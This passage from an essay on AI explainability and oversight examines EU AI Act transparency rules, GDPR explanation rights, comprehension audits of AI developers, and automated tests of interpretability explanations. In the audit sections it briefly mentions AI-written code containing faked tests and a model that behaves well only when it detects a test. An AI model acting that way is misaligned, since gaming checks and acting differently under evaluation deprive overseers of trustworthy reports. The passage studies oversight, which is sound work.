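Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a very cautious update with a rather high threshold, and they expect national courts to apply it differently. They also report a more basic criticism, that a benchmark built on the typical consumer is poorly suited to digital services that can detect or even create weaknesses in individual users.

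The point about emphasis applies to explanations of AI decisions. A rejection letter could truthfully list ten factors, with the applicant's test result at the top and the career break that decided the outcome at the bottom. An explanation can also please readers without informing them, as Kalff and Simbeck found with their hiring dashboard. Many bad explanations would look adequate if they were judged by an imagined reader immune to these effects.

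### How the Commission constructs the reader of an AI notice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, bring the concept of the average consumer into AI law. They cover Article 50 of the AI Act and are meant to guide the authorities that enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

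Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. There is an exception if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use. A provider that wants to use the exception has to demonstrate that it applies. The Commission asks it to work through the following steps:

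1. Identify the audience. This includes the people the provider wants to reach and anyone else who is reasonably likely to interact with the system. A chatbot on an open website or a robot in a public square therefore has a wider audience than its target customers.

2. Work out how well-informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience is. The provider should consider how much these people know about digital technology and AI, as well as social, cultural and linguistic factors.

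3. Ask whether that person would find it obvious that she is interacting directly with an AI system.

A provider must expect less knowledge and attention from the average member of its audience if that audience is likely to include children, older people or people with disabilities. It may be able to expect more if only professionals or specialists can use the system.

A coding assistant available only to professional developers passes the test because they would not reasonably expect to be dealing with a human and can easily recognise a machine's suggestions. A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal fails, so its provider has to tell people what it is.

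The Commission wants authorities to read the exception narrowly because it removes a protection. People may know that chatbots exist and still not realise they are talking to one. AI systems are also becoming harder to distinguish from humans, so the exception should cover only cases where an average person in the audience would have "almost no doubt left".

This method is in some tension with its results. A few children among a million adults would barely change the average. Yet the Commission also says that a provider can't rely on the exception if the system is open to the general public and that public includes vulnerable people to whom the system's nature is less obvious. For most products open to everyone, whether the exception applies then effectively depends on the least capable foreseeable users. This reading fits one of the Commission's examples, in which AI characters in a single-player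 video game fall within the exception if their nature is obvious to *all* users, including vulnerable ones.

This result is sensible, even though it fits poorly with the idea of an average. A provider that loses the exception only has to add a short notice, while a user who mistakes a machine for a person may trust it with something important.

The notice must be easy to spot and understand, including for children or people with disabilities if they are foreseeable readers. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough. A bare statement that "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) is also not enough, although it is accurate and would meet a standard based on skilled readers, since any AI engineer would understand it.

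### A different audience for deepfakes

The final guidelines use a different audience for deepfakes. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and that "a person" would mistake for genuine. The Commission states that deployers have to consider the range of people who may foreseeably see the content, not a hypothetical average person. Content that would fool only the children, older viewers or people who know little about AI in that audience may count as a deepfake.

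The deployer only has to consider the audience it can reasonably foresee. If it shows a video in a company newsletter, for example, it doesn't have to assume the general public will see it.

The difference follows the wording of the Act, which describes an informed and careful person in the chatbot exception but mentions only "a person" in the definition of a deepfake. It also makes practical sense, because a fake video of a politician does damage by fooling some viewers, no matter how many others recognize it as fake.

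Readers of all these notices only have to understand that something is AI or came from AI. An explanation of a decision is harder to understand, and the same ordinary person may need much more help with it.

### "Intelligible" under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires organisations to give people information that is short, open, easy to find and "intelligible", and to word it plainly. In guidance revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, took "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information.

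The Working Party expected an organisation to know enough about the people whose data it collects to judge what they would understand. A company that deals with working professionals can assume they understand more than children would, and a company that is unsure can test its text on users.

This closely resembles the Commission's later method for chatbots, in which the organisation also identifies an audience and imagines its average member. It has the same weakness. Applicants for a warehouse job may include graduates and people who read the local language with difficulty, and some of them will not understand a letter written for the average applicant.

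### A credit score and a €10 phone contract

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what such an explanation must contain.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. This account was simple enough, but it didn't explain the refusal, and the Viennese court hearing the case saw clear signs that it didn't match the facts.

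That court appointed an expert to say what information CK should receive. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

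This is close to what a patent lawyer would want for a skilled reader. A statistician could probably use it to recalculate the score, but many people who have been refused a phone contract could not.

The Court of Justice had a different reader in mind. It began with the word "meaningful", whose meaning varies across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses one for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean that the information is intelligible or that it is valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and intelligible.

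People have a right to contest an automated decision and to express their point of view about it. The Court reasoned that these rights would not fully serve their purpose unless people could first understand the reasons for the decision. CK therefore had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. In the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the Court of Justice's press release adds "how they have been used". The Court suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

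The words "actually applied" are as important as the demand for simplicity. The Court held that if the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" account, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the real profiling.

The Court did not settle how capable a reader the company should assume. Parts of the judgment refer to what "the data subject" can understand, which might mean CK herself, with her particular abilities. That reading would bring back the variable standard that Tindal rejected. The Working Party's average member of the audience is a more workable standard, although a company that already knows a particular person can't follow its letter has little excuse for sending it unchanged.

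### Article 86 and decisions with a human in them

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but the hiring tool leaves the final decision to a recruiter. The Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employer could still argue that its recruiters use their own judgment.

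Article 86 of the AI Act covers such cases more directly. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human is involved. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, except for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

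Article 86 doesn't specify to whom the explanation must be clear. The affected person is the obvious candidate, since the Act's preamble says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

The required content of the explanation is less certain. An employer might write that its software ranked the applicant 140th out of 200 and that a recruiter interviewed the top twenty. Any reasonable person could understand that letter, and it accurately describes the system's role. But it doesn't tell the applicant why he came 140th, so he has little to contest. The preamble and the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both favour a fuller answer, although that case concerned a phone contract and was decided under a different law, so it can't settle what this one means.

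The employer owes the explanation but depends on its suppliers for most of the relevant information, so it has to get that information when it buys the tool.

### When a simple explanation misdescribes a complex system

The main objection to using the ordinary reader as the standard is that explanations may become less accurate. A large model can combine thousands of details about an applicant, and the effect of one often depends on the others. "Your score was low because you have limited leadership experience" may be roughly right for one person and wrong for another with nearly the same CV. An ordinary reader can't tell whether the explanation is right, so a rule that rewards simplicity may reward explanations that are plausible but wrong. The phrase "equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it apparently misdescribed what had happened to CK.

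The usual reply is that different readers can be owed different documents, so the applicant gets a short account and an auditor or authority gets the evidence behind it.

EU law already does this in places. Providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks in their output, which the Commission expects to benefit the general public as well as authorities, researchers, journalists and online platforms. Deployers can't rely on these hidden marks and must separately label deepfakes so that viewers can recognise them without a special tool. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to secrets in CK's case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

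Giving different readers separate explanations solves the problem only if the explanations are consistent. A company could send applicants a reassuring but false summary while keeping an accurate technical file, and each document would satisfy its own reader. Someone therefore has to check the summary against the evidence.

The Court's suggestion about different data makes this check fairly easy. Suppose the employer tells the applicant that his score was 58 and would have been 71 without the career break. He can follow that without knowing any statistics. An auditor can verify it with an ablation test that removes the break from the CV, and if the test confirms it, this simple statement is also exactly true.

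But it isn't complete, because the employer chooses which change to report and may prefer a harmless one, such as adding a missing certificate, to one that suggests discrimination. So the auditor should also look for changes that would have affected the score more.

The timing of the check also matters. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK sufficient information. The City of Vienna declined to enforce that decision because it thought the company had already done enough. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, and few people will pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. Routine audits of the explanations companies send out would protect many more people than a right that depends on their persistence.

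Layering can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Bodkin and colleagues would excuse developers who can't trace a model's behaviour to its root causes, but the Court of Justice made no such allowance for complexity in fully automated decisions about people. A company may be able to satisfy the Court by accurately reporting how different data would have changed the result, even if it doesn't understand the model's internals. If it can't establish that, it will struggle to give the required explanation.

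## The people responsible for the system as the readers

A third approach makes the people responsible for a system the reference overseers, so the system counts as understandable if they actually understand it. For the hiring tool, these people include the recruiter, who sees the ranking while she can still change it, and the engineers who built the tool, who can change how it ranks everyone. The rejected applicant and the outside auditor usually see the tool's work after it has produced a ranking.

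The argument for this approach is that oversight is meant to prevent harm, and understanding prevents harm only if someone who has it can also act on it, by overruling a score, stopping the system or delaying a release. If a skilled auditor could work out that the tool misreads career breaks but the recruiter on duty can't, applicants with career breaks will still lose their interviews that day. Real recruiters also get tired, change jobs and may have to approve 200 rankings in a morning, which a standard based on an imagined reader doesn't account for.

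Another advantage of real people is that an auditor can test what they understand, for example by asking the recruiter what a score of 58 means. Patent offices and courts have to argue about what a hypothetical skilled or reasonable person would have understood.

A weakness of requiring that the people responsible for a system understand it is that the result depends on whom the company employs. A company would pass with an obscure system if it had one brilliant engineer, and fail with a clear one if it put nobody competent in charge. The people responsible also usually want the system to succeed, so they are poor judges of their own understanding. A workable rule therefore needs to set a minimum level of competence for them and have someone outside the team examine their understanding.

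### What the AI Act expects of deployers

The EU AI Act treats the people who use high-risk systems as the readers. It divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, although they won't apply to hiring software until December 2027.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text with the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

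When the deployer is a company, the instructions may have several readers. The company's lawyer, software buyer and recruiter may each find a different part hard to understand.

Article 14 is more precise because it concerns the human beings who do the overseeing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the wording. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables these people to:

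- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

An examiner could test most of these abilities. But the Act requires the provider only to enable them, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A clear manual might satisfy that duty even if nobody reads it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

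Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority matters as much as knowledge because a recruiter who correctly distrusts a ranking can't protect anyone if her manager has told her never to depart from it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Unlike the general duty, this rule gives the overseers a definite task.

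### The provider designs first and the deployer chooses later

Article 9(5) requires a provider to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, as well as the likely context of use. According to *Recital 72* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the instructions should take into account the "foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers".

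These provisions are circular. The provider has to finish designing the system before selling it, so it designs for the overseer it expects. The deployer later appoints someone with the "necessary" competence, but what competence is necessary depends on the provider's design. The Act doesn't fix either the design or the overseer's competence first.

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool writes its instructions for recruiters who know some statistics, but the bank that buys the tool gives the job to a trainee who doesn't know what a false positive is. If the trainee misses a pattern of bad rankings, the provider can reasonably blame the bank under the text for appointing her, and the bank can just as reasonably reply that the provider owed it instructions it could understand.

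The word "foreseeable" helps a little, because a provider that markets its tool to small firms without statisticians can't easily claim it expected statisticians. But "target deployers" gives the provider some control over who counts as its reader, since it decides whom to target.

A provider could avoid the circularity by stating in the instructions what an overseer needs to know, and testing the instructions on people who know that much and no more. The instructions already have to describe the human oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. A deployer who ignored a clearly stated qualification would find it hard to defend that choice. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but for the purpose of carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

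The July 2026 amendments weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26(2) still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but a regulator can no longer use Article 4 to argue that everyone who works with AI must reach some minimum level of AI literacy.

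CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) treats the practical meaning of Article 13 as an open question. It describes the Act's breadth as a central difficulty, since the same words have to cover very different technologies and uses. That breadth is a good reason for the Act not to specify a single level of knowledge, but each provider could still specify one for its own product.

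### Clinicians and pilots

US medical-device law also relies on a professional's ability to check a machine's advice. Under a 2016 statute, software that makes recommendations to health care professionals can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets several conditions. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion, even if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

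The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this kind of software in January 2026. The agency asks developers to identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, explain in plain language how its algorithm works, and describe the data and studies behind it. Software for time-critical decisions generally doesn't qualify, because a clinician who has to act within minutes may be unable to review any of this.

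The FDA test is more definite than the AI Act's because it specifies what the clinician must be able to do, which is to reach her own view of the recommendation. But software can pass even if busy clinicians never review its reasoning, as long as they could. Software that fails isn't banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a device, which usually shifts attention from whether a clinician can follow the reasoning to whether the product is safe and effective.

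The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two audiences for explanations in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which guides companies seeking approval. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need explanations while developing a system or studying it after a flight, whereas pilots and other end users need them during operations. The company should match the detail and timing of an end user's explanation to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, so that the user can judge whether the system's output is appropriate.

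Aviation also has a good solution to the circularity in the AI Act. Pilots need a licence and, for many aircraft, a separate rating for that type. The manufacturer therefore knows much of what its reader has learned, and an airline can't lawfully replace that reader with a trainee from another department. A doctor's licence provides some of the same assurance, although it is little evidence that she understands a particular piece of software. Recruiters need no licence, so the provider and the deployer of a hiring tool have nothing comparable to rely on.

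### How much a responsible person must retain

A licence shows what someone knew when she qualified. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about what happens to that knowledge if she then spends years approving the output of an AI system that is usually right. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person in a given role must retain for her oversight to be meaningful. Below that threshold, she can still approve outputs but can no longer govern the system.

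The threshold combines three capacities, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another.

*Verification* is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, even when it reads fluently. *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning for a decision, including its assumptions and trade-offs, when the system fails. *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or escalate.

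An examiner could test the recruiter by planting an error in the tool's summary of a CV and seeing whether she finds it. He could ask her to shortlist five applicants without the tool and defend her choices. He could also include a CV in a language the tool handles badly and see whether she sends it to someone else. Lin and colleagues suggest similar checks for other jobs, such as asking doctors to review charts with deliberate errors or programmers to diagnose planted bugs.

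Lin and colleagues want people to take these checks without AI assistance, because the AI may be unavailable or wrong when they most need to understand the task. They don't ask people to keep every manual skill. A programmer can forget syntax as long as she can reason about what the software must never do and how it might fail.

Their proposal also covers what to do when nobody in a role can meet the threshold. The organisation can redesign the system so that people do more of the reasoning, change the role by adding a second reviewer or limiting the system's autonomy, or move responsibility to a team that can exercise it. Until it does, whoever created the arrangement should be responsible. This safeguard is valuable because making named individuals responsible for understanding a system could otherwise give a company people to blame.

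Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a critical level, but they don't measure that level or give evidence that the decline is that abrupt. They describe this threshold as a precondition for accountability, not as a regulatory proposal. A regulator who wanted to use it would have to choose the pass mark, and might find that understanding declines gradually, with no natural place to set one.

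### Evidence that AI use weakens understanding

The best experimental evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

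The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library. It left out writing code, since a programmer can easily look up syntax. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without it, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was largest for debugging, the skill an overseer needs when something goes wrong.

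In exchange, the developers with AI finished only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). They did all complete the second task, which four of the 26 developers without AI did not. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers by six patterns of use. Four people who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who only asked about concepts and solved their own errors averaged 65%. Two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own methods, the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

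The experiment is good evidence that AI can stop people from coming to understand something new, but it doesn't show that experts lose understanding they already have, which is the main worry of Lin and colleagues. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so we don't know how much either group remembered a month later. The assistant used in the experiment is also old by now. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that write code without waiting for questions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

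However, in a large preregistered experiment by Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more on a writing test the next day than those who practised without it. People asked to forecast the result had expected the reverse. The tool may have helped by supplying good examples. A cover letter is a complete example that a reader can study and imitate, whereas working code can hide the reasoning a programmer needs to fix it. The two experiments are therefore reasonably compatible, and neither supports a general claim that using AI makes people understand less.

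The evidence about AI developers is less direct. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also studied pull requests (proposed code changes) in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for other changes.

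The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code over the same period. If reviewers had written the same number of comments across that much more code, the rate would have fallen by about 65%. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed also stayed near 80% where there was no sign of AI use. The figures mostly suggest that human attention has not kept up with the volume of code, and they don't measure what anyone understood.

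### Comprehension audits for developers

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed "comprehension audits", in which outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development. The aim is to measure directly how well those people understand the work. No frontier laboratory has adopted the audits, and nobody has yet run a pilot.

The unit of the audit is a contribution, a meaningful piece of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the laboratory trains its models. One contribution may involve hundreds of changes to the code or hundreds of AI agents working at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much an AI system did.

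The auditors need the technical knowledge of subject experts and a period of training inside the laboratory. They read the code, designs, results and decision records before they notify the team. They hold the meeting soon after the notice, so that the team can't spend a week learning what it should have understood when it approved the work. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails, and the auditors follow up on weak answers.

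Team members may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or generate answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after making the contribution. The auditors may use AI more freely to prepare, but they have to run the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding. Without these rules, one AI system could end up explaining another's work to a third, with people only relaying the explanations.

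Shen and Tamkin's study shows why such rules need enforcement. In their first pilot, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cheating is harder in a live conversation with an expert, though a remote meeting would need some precautions.

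The standard applies to the team as a whole. Each important question must have at least one team member who can answer it, but no one has to be able to answer them all. This is realistic for work that combines data, software and statistics, and patent law accepts teams for much the same reason. Bodkin and colleagues also require the team to explain how the components work together.

They divide the required understanding into three tiers:

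- **Deep understanding** of the architecture and design, the behaviour of the software, and the process the team followed.
- **Familiarity** with the key findings and the analysis of results, including failures and anomalies.
- **Limited understanding** of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, where the team doesn't have to know more than the industry generally does.

The result of the audit is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in a less important area and sets a deadline for fixing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the affected development and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team understands the work. If failures are repeated, a unit's authority to release anything can be suspended and earlier releases can be rolled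 back. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in place during the appeal.

Unlike a training programme, the pause gives a laboratory a commercial reason to keep its staff informed, because ignorance can delay a product. It also gives everyone involved a reason to hide ignorance, so Bodkin and colleagues want to protect individuals from discipline or bad performance reviews after a failed audit. That protection would be hard to maintain because colleagues would know whose answer had stopped the release, even if no manager wrote it down.

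OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand, but the access would make such tests possible. It would also be much like the access auditors would get at the deeper levels in existing proposals for frontier audits.

### How many audits are enough

A laboratory produces far too many contributions to audit them all, so the auditors would examine a sample. They can work out how large it must be with a short calculation.

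Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the auditors pick one at random, it passes with probability 1 − *p*. If they pick *n* and the results are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To reach a chosen probability of detection *d*, the auditors set this expression equal to *d* and solve for *n*:

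*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For a failure rate of 25% and a detection probability of 99%, this gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or about 16.01. The auditors need 17 audits, because 16 would leave them just short at 98.998%. The same formula produces the rest of the table that Bodkin and colleagues give:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
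|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a small burden for a large laboratory, and it would almost certainly expose the problem if the people responsible for the work could not understand 25% of it. But if 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have only a 58% chance of finding one. A laboratory that passed all 17 could still have a failure rate of about 16%, because a laboratory with that rate would pass them all about one time in twenty. To catch rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors choose some audits based on warning signs, such as a sudden drop in human review.

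The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise a lack of understanding with probability *s*, each audit finds a failure with probability *ps*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. With a 25% failure rate and auditors who recognise 60% of the failures they examine, a 99% chance of detection takes 29 audits instead of 17.

Auditors can also wrongly fail teams that do understand their work. If they did this 5% of the time, 17 audits of a laboratory where every team understood its work would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false failure. Each false failure would pause some of the laboratory's work. A laboratory would quickly lose patience with that, so the auditors' accuracy matters at least as much as their number.

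Independence is a safer assumption than it may seem if the auditors draw contributions at random from the whole laboratory. It becomes a problem if they save time by auditing several contributions from the same team, because team members share habits and later audits would mostly repeat the first one's findings.

### The lowest tier

The third tier is the most questionable part of the design, but it keeps the audits feasible, because even a frontier model's developers can't fully explain its behaviour. The audits would still establish that people understand what they *can* understand, such as the training data, the code and the experiments.

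Requiring the people responsible for a system to understand it is a sensible starting point and addresses many problems. Engineers who have never looked at AI-written code may miss a faked test or an experiment that measured the wrong thing. Such a flaw can pass into a trained model, where it is hard to remove and may be impossible to detect. Engineers don't need a theory of deep learning to catch it before then.

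But the tier sets the bar by what the industry already understands, so the bar falls if the whole industry comes to understand less. Courts have faced this problem in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to provide working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm. Few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but that a whole industry may lag behind. Auditors could apply the same rule by asking what a team could have learned with available methods, whether or not its competitors used them.

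The tier also leaves out much of what people fear most about frontier models. A team that could explain every step of its training process and reported every result accurately would pass, even if it had no idea that its model behaves well only when it detects a test. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their audits are a warning system and a brake, and don't make automated AI research safe. They also don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension, so a team that took a reckless shortcut could pass if it understood what it was doing.

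A regulator could ask for more without demanding explanations that nobody has. It could require the team to identify which behaviours it can't explain, describe what evidence would reveal a dangerous one, and show that it had looked for that evidence. An honest "we don't know why the model does this" would then be acceptable, as long as the team had checked whether the behaviour was dangerous.

Bodkin and colleagues have designed a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the true rate is 10%. Two auditors would spend about three months on it, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the laboratory's staff would spend about 150 hours. A failure would have no binding consequences during the pilot. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors found no gaps, it could mean either that the staff were well informed or that the test was useless. One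 remedy would be to also test a few volunteers who had studied a contribution only briefly and had no part in making it. If the auditors passed them too, the laboratory would know that the test was at fault.

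## Readers who are, or are helped by, AI

An audit team can question people about only a small sample of what a laboratory's AI systems produce, and even a single answer can involve a lot of reading. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), one language model wrote an average of 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before answering each exam question. Anyone who has to follow thousands of such texts will use AI tools, so a rule based on an overseer reading alone is unrealistic.

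AI readers are also convenient for whoever runs the test. A regulator can keep the model, its version and its instructions the same and repeat the test on next year's system. Human readers learn from the first test, and they cost more. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate that each consumer survey costs the US government $65,000.

### Three jobs for the AI

An AI system can help a person read. For example, the recruiter might ask an assistant which lines of a CV lowered a score. She is still the reference overseer, and what matters is whether she judges the score better with the assistant than without it.

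AI can also stand in for a human reader. An employer might show a rejection letter to a thousand simulated applicants before sending it to a real one. This test is useful only if the simulated applicants respond as real ones would.

An AI can also be the reader itself, so that a system counts as understandable if another AI can follow it. It then matters less whether the AI reader resembles a person, but somebody has to explain what its understanding is useful for.

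### People who read with AI help

Human overseers can use help from AI. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that human evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw critiques from models trained to describe such flaws. However, it is easier to confirm a flaw that a critique points out than to notice one that it missed. Comprehension audits guard against missed flaws by making auditors justify their grade from their own understanding, however much AI they used to prepare.

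Patent law has to decide how much AI tools raise the ability of its skilled person. On 30 April 2024, the US patent office asked the public fifteen questions about AI, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024). They included whether the "person" has to be human, how the availability of AI tools affects that person's level of skill, and how the office should determine which tools are in common use (DWW, *US Patent and Trademark Office Requests Comments on Impact of AI*). The office then announced a public listening session (USPTO, *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA*).

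The answers affect how a patent's claims are interpreted, as well as obviousness and disclosure. Jones Day's *USPTO Announces Request for Comments* (2024) points out that the skilled person is also the benchmark for what the claims mean.

A more capable skilled person needs less explanation but also finds more inventions obvious, so patent applicants have some reason not to exaggerate what that person's AI tools can do. The provider of an AI system has no such reason, because every tool it attributes to the reader lets it explain less. An audit rule should therefore name the permitted tools and require a check that the reader has them. An auditor may have software for inspecting a model's internals, but a rejected job applicant probably has a free chatbot and no access to the hiring tool.

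### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to see whether a reader can use it to predict what the system will do. OpenAI researchers automated this test in 2023 for neurons, the small units inside a language model whose activity rises and falls as the model processes text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes their method:

1. A language model receives passages that activate a neuron and writes a short explanation, such as "words about courts".
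2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers compare these predictions with the neuron's real activity.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activity *a*:

*r* = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*aᵢ* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² · Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, and 0 means no linear relationship. If the real values at four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 5, predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 2 score 1, even though the last two are too low. The score therefore measures how well the predictions match when a neuron responds, and errors of scale don't affect it.

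OpenAI's researchers scored explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and only about 1,000 reached 0.8. A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple description, that the explanation is bad, or that GPT-4 misapplied a good explanation.

Researchers now often apply the method to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into components, called features, that are supposed to be easier to describe. They have also simplified the task with "fuzzing", in which the scorer only has to say whether a highlighted token activates the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that fuzzing suits human evaluators better, and warns that choices made while generating explanations can influence their scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that such pipeline choices dominate the variation in scores.

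A more basic problem is that the scorer may not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) explains that researchers replaced human readers with language models because human studies are difficult to scale, and reports that these models can bypass the explanations they are meant to test. An AI asked to predict the hiring tool's decision from an explanation and a CV could guess the decision from the CV alone.

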